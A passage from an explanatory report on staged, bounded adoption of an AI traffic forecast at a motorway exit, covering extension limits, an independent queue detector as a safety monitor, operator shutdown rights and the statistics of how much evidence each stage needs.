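| Bounded automatic action | Add up to 5 seconds, later 10 | A year with at most 12 uses of the queue detector and no blocked fire station | A breach that requires a return to advice, or any queue on the motorway |
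| Wider authority | Longer extensions, or more exits | A new safety case for each addition | The same triggers, applied to each addition separately |

Running the forecast alongside live operation reveals faults that don't appear in clean historical data, such as late readings and a sensor that stops reporting in heavy rain. It can't show how traffic responds to the extensions, because none are made at this stage. Simulation can only partly show this, since simulated drivers may not behave like real ones. The automatic stage therefore starts with 5-second extensions, so that a mistake holds back two or three side-street vehicles per cycle instead of five.

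During the automatic stage, the software withholds all extensions on a randomly chosen fifth of rush hours. Staff can use those rush hours to check whether the bound for an unextended green still holds, which they could not otherwise do once the forecast is changing the queue. They can also check whether the extensions reduce the number of times the queue detector acts. Withholding extensions is safe because the reactive plan already meets the top claim.

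Evidence from one stage doesn't automatically support the next. If the limit rose from 10 to 20 seconds, each extension could leave ten more vehicles on the side street, and four in a row could leave 40, more than the street can hold. The forecast and its coverage would be unchanged, but the limit would no longer protect the fire station. A retrained model goes back to running alongside live operation, even if it is more accurate on past data.

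Moving down a stage should be much easier than moving up. Any operator on duty should be able to switch the forecast off without asking permission. Moving up should require the signature of someone who did not build the model and whose performance targets don't depend on its use.

### How much proof to require

The five stages take more than two years at one exit, and an agency eager to start could object that the delay itself does harm. Suppose the forecast would cut uses of the queue detector from 15 to 8 a year at each of the agency's 30 similar exits. Waiting two years would then mean 420 more uses, each with nearly two minutes of red for a side street. At one failure per 1,000 uses, the wait would also carry about a one in three chance of a motorway queue that earlier adoption would have prevented. Nobody demanded comparable proof for the existing signal plans, so a strict standard for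 forecasts alone keeps the current arrangement in place whether or not it is safer.

The opposing view is that some errors are too serious to allow any experiment. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* takes this position on detecting obstacles on railway tracks, and says AI is not used there because lives depend on the result. The arithmetic supports this view for a forecast that acts without other protection. To show directly that such a forecast would let a queue reach the motorway no more than once in 50 years, or 12,500 rush hours, the agency would need about 37,500 rush hours without a failure, which would take 150 years at one rush hour per weekday.

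Limiting what the forecast can do changes what the agency has to prove. With an independent queue detector, the agency can split the claim into two parts. The first is that the detector acts no more than 20 times a year, which can be shown at 95% confidence by a year in which it acts 12 times or fewer. The second is that the detector and the green signal that follows fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. Showing this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or ten months of daily tests at ten identical installations.

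*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a similar argument for cars. A separate monitor detects when the AI has failed without warning and puts the car into a safe state, so the safety case can rest on the monitor. The argument is stronger at the exit, because a stationary queue over a detector is much easier to recognise than a mistake in a car's view of the road.

The division works only if the two protections fail independently. If the forecast uses readings from the same detector that guards the motorway, one stuck sensor can make both miss a growing queue. When the forecast works well, the detector rarely acts and can be broken for months before anyone notices, so the detector at the exit is tested every morning. The tests must also check that the controller responds when the detector registers a queue.

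Limits also reduce the benefit. A 10-second limit is too tight to hold back a surge of 30 vehicles a minute, and TR 5469 warns that overly tight limits can leave an AI component doing little more than the limiter would do alone. An agency may then be tempted to loosen the limits after a quiet year, but a quiet year with a 10-second limit provides very little evidence about a 20-second one.

For the exit, the case for starting early is stronger than the case for waiting. Once the forecast has run alongside live operation and the detector has passed its tests, 5-second extensions carry little risk and produce evidence that further waiting would not. This reasoning does not apply to an evacuation route, where drivers may be unable to turn back and no detector can clear the road ahead of them. There, the forecast should stay at the advice stage, however good its coverage, until the agency has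 a protection that works when the forecast is wrong.
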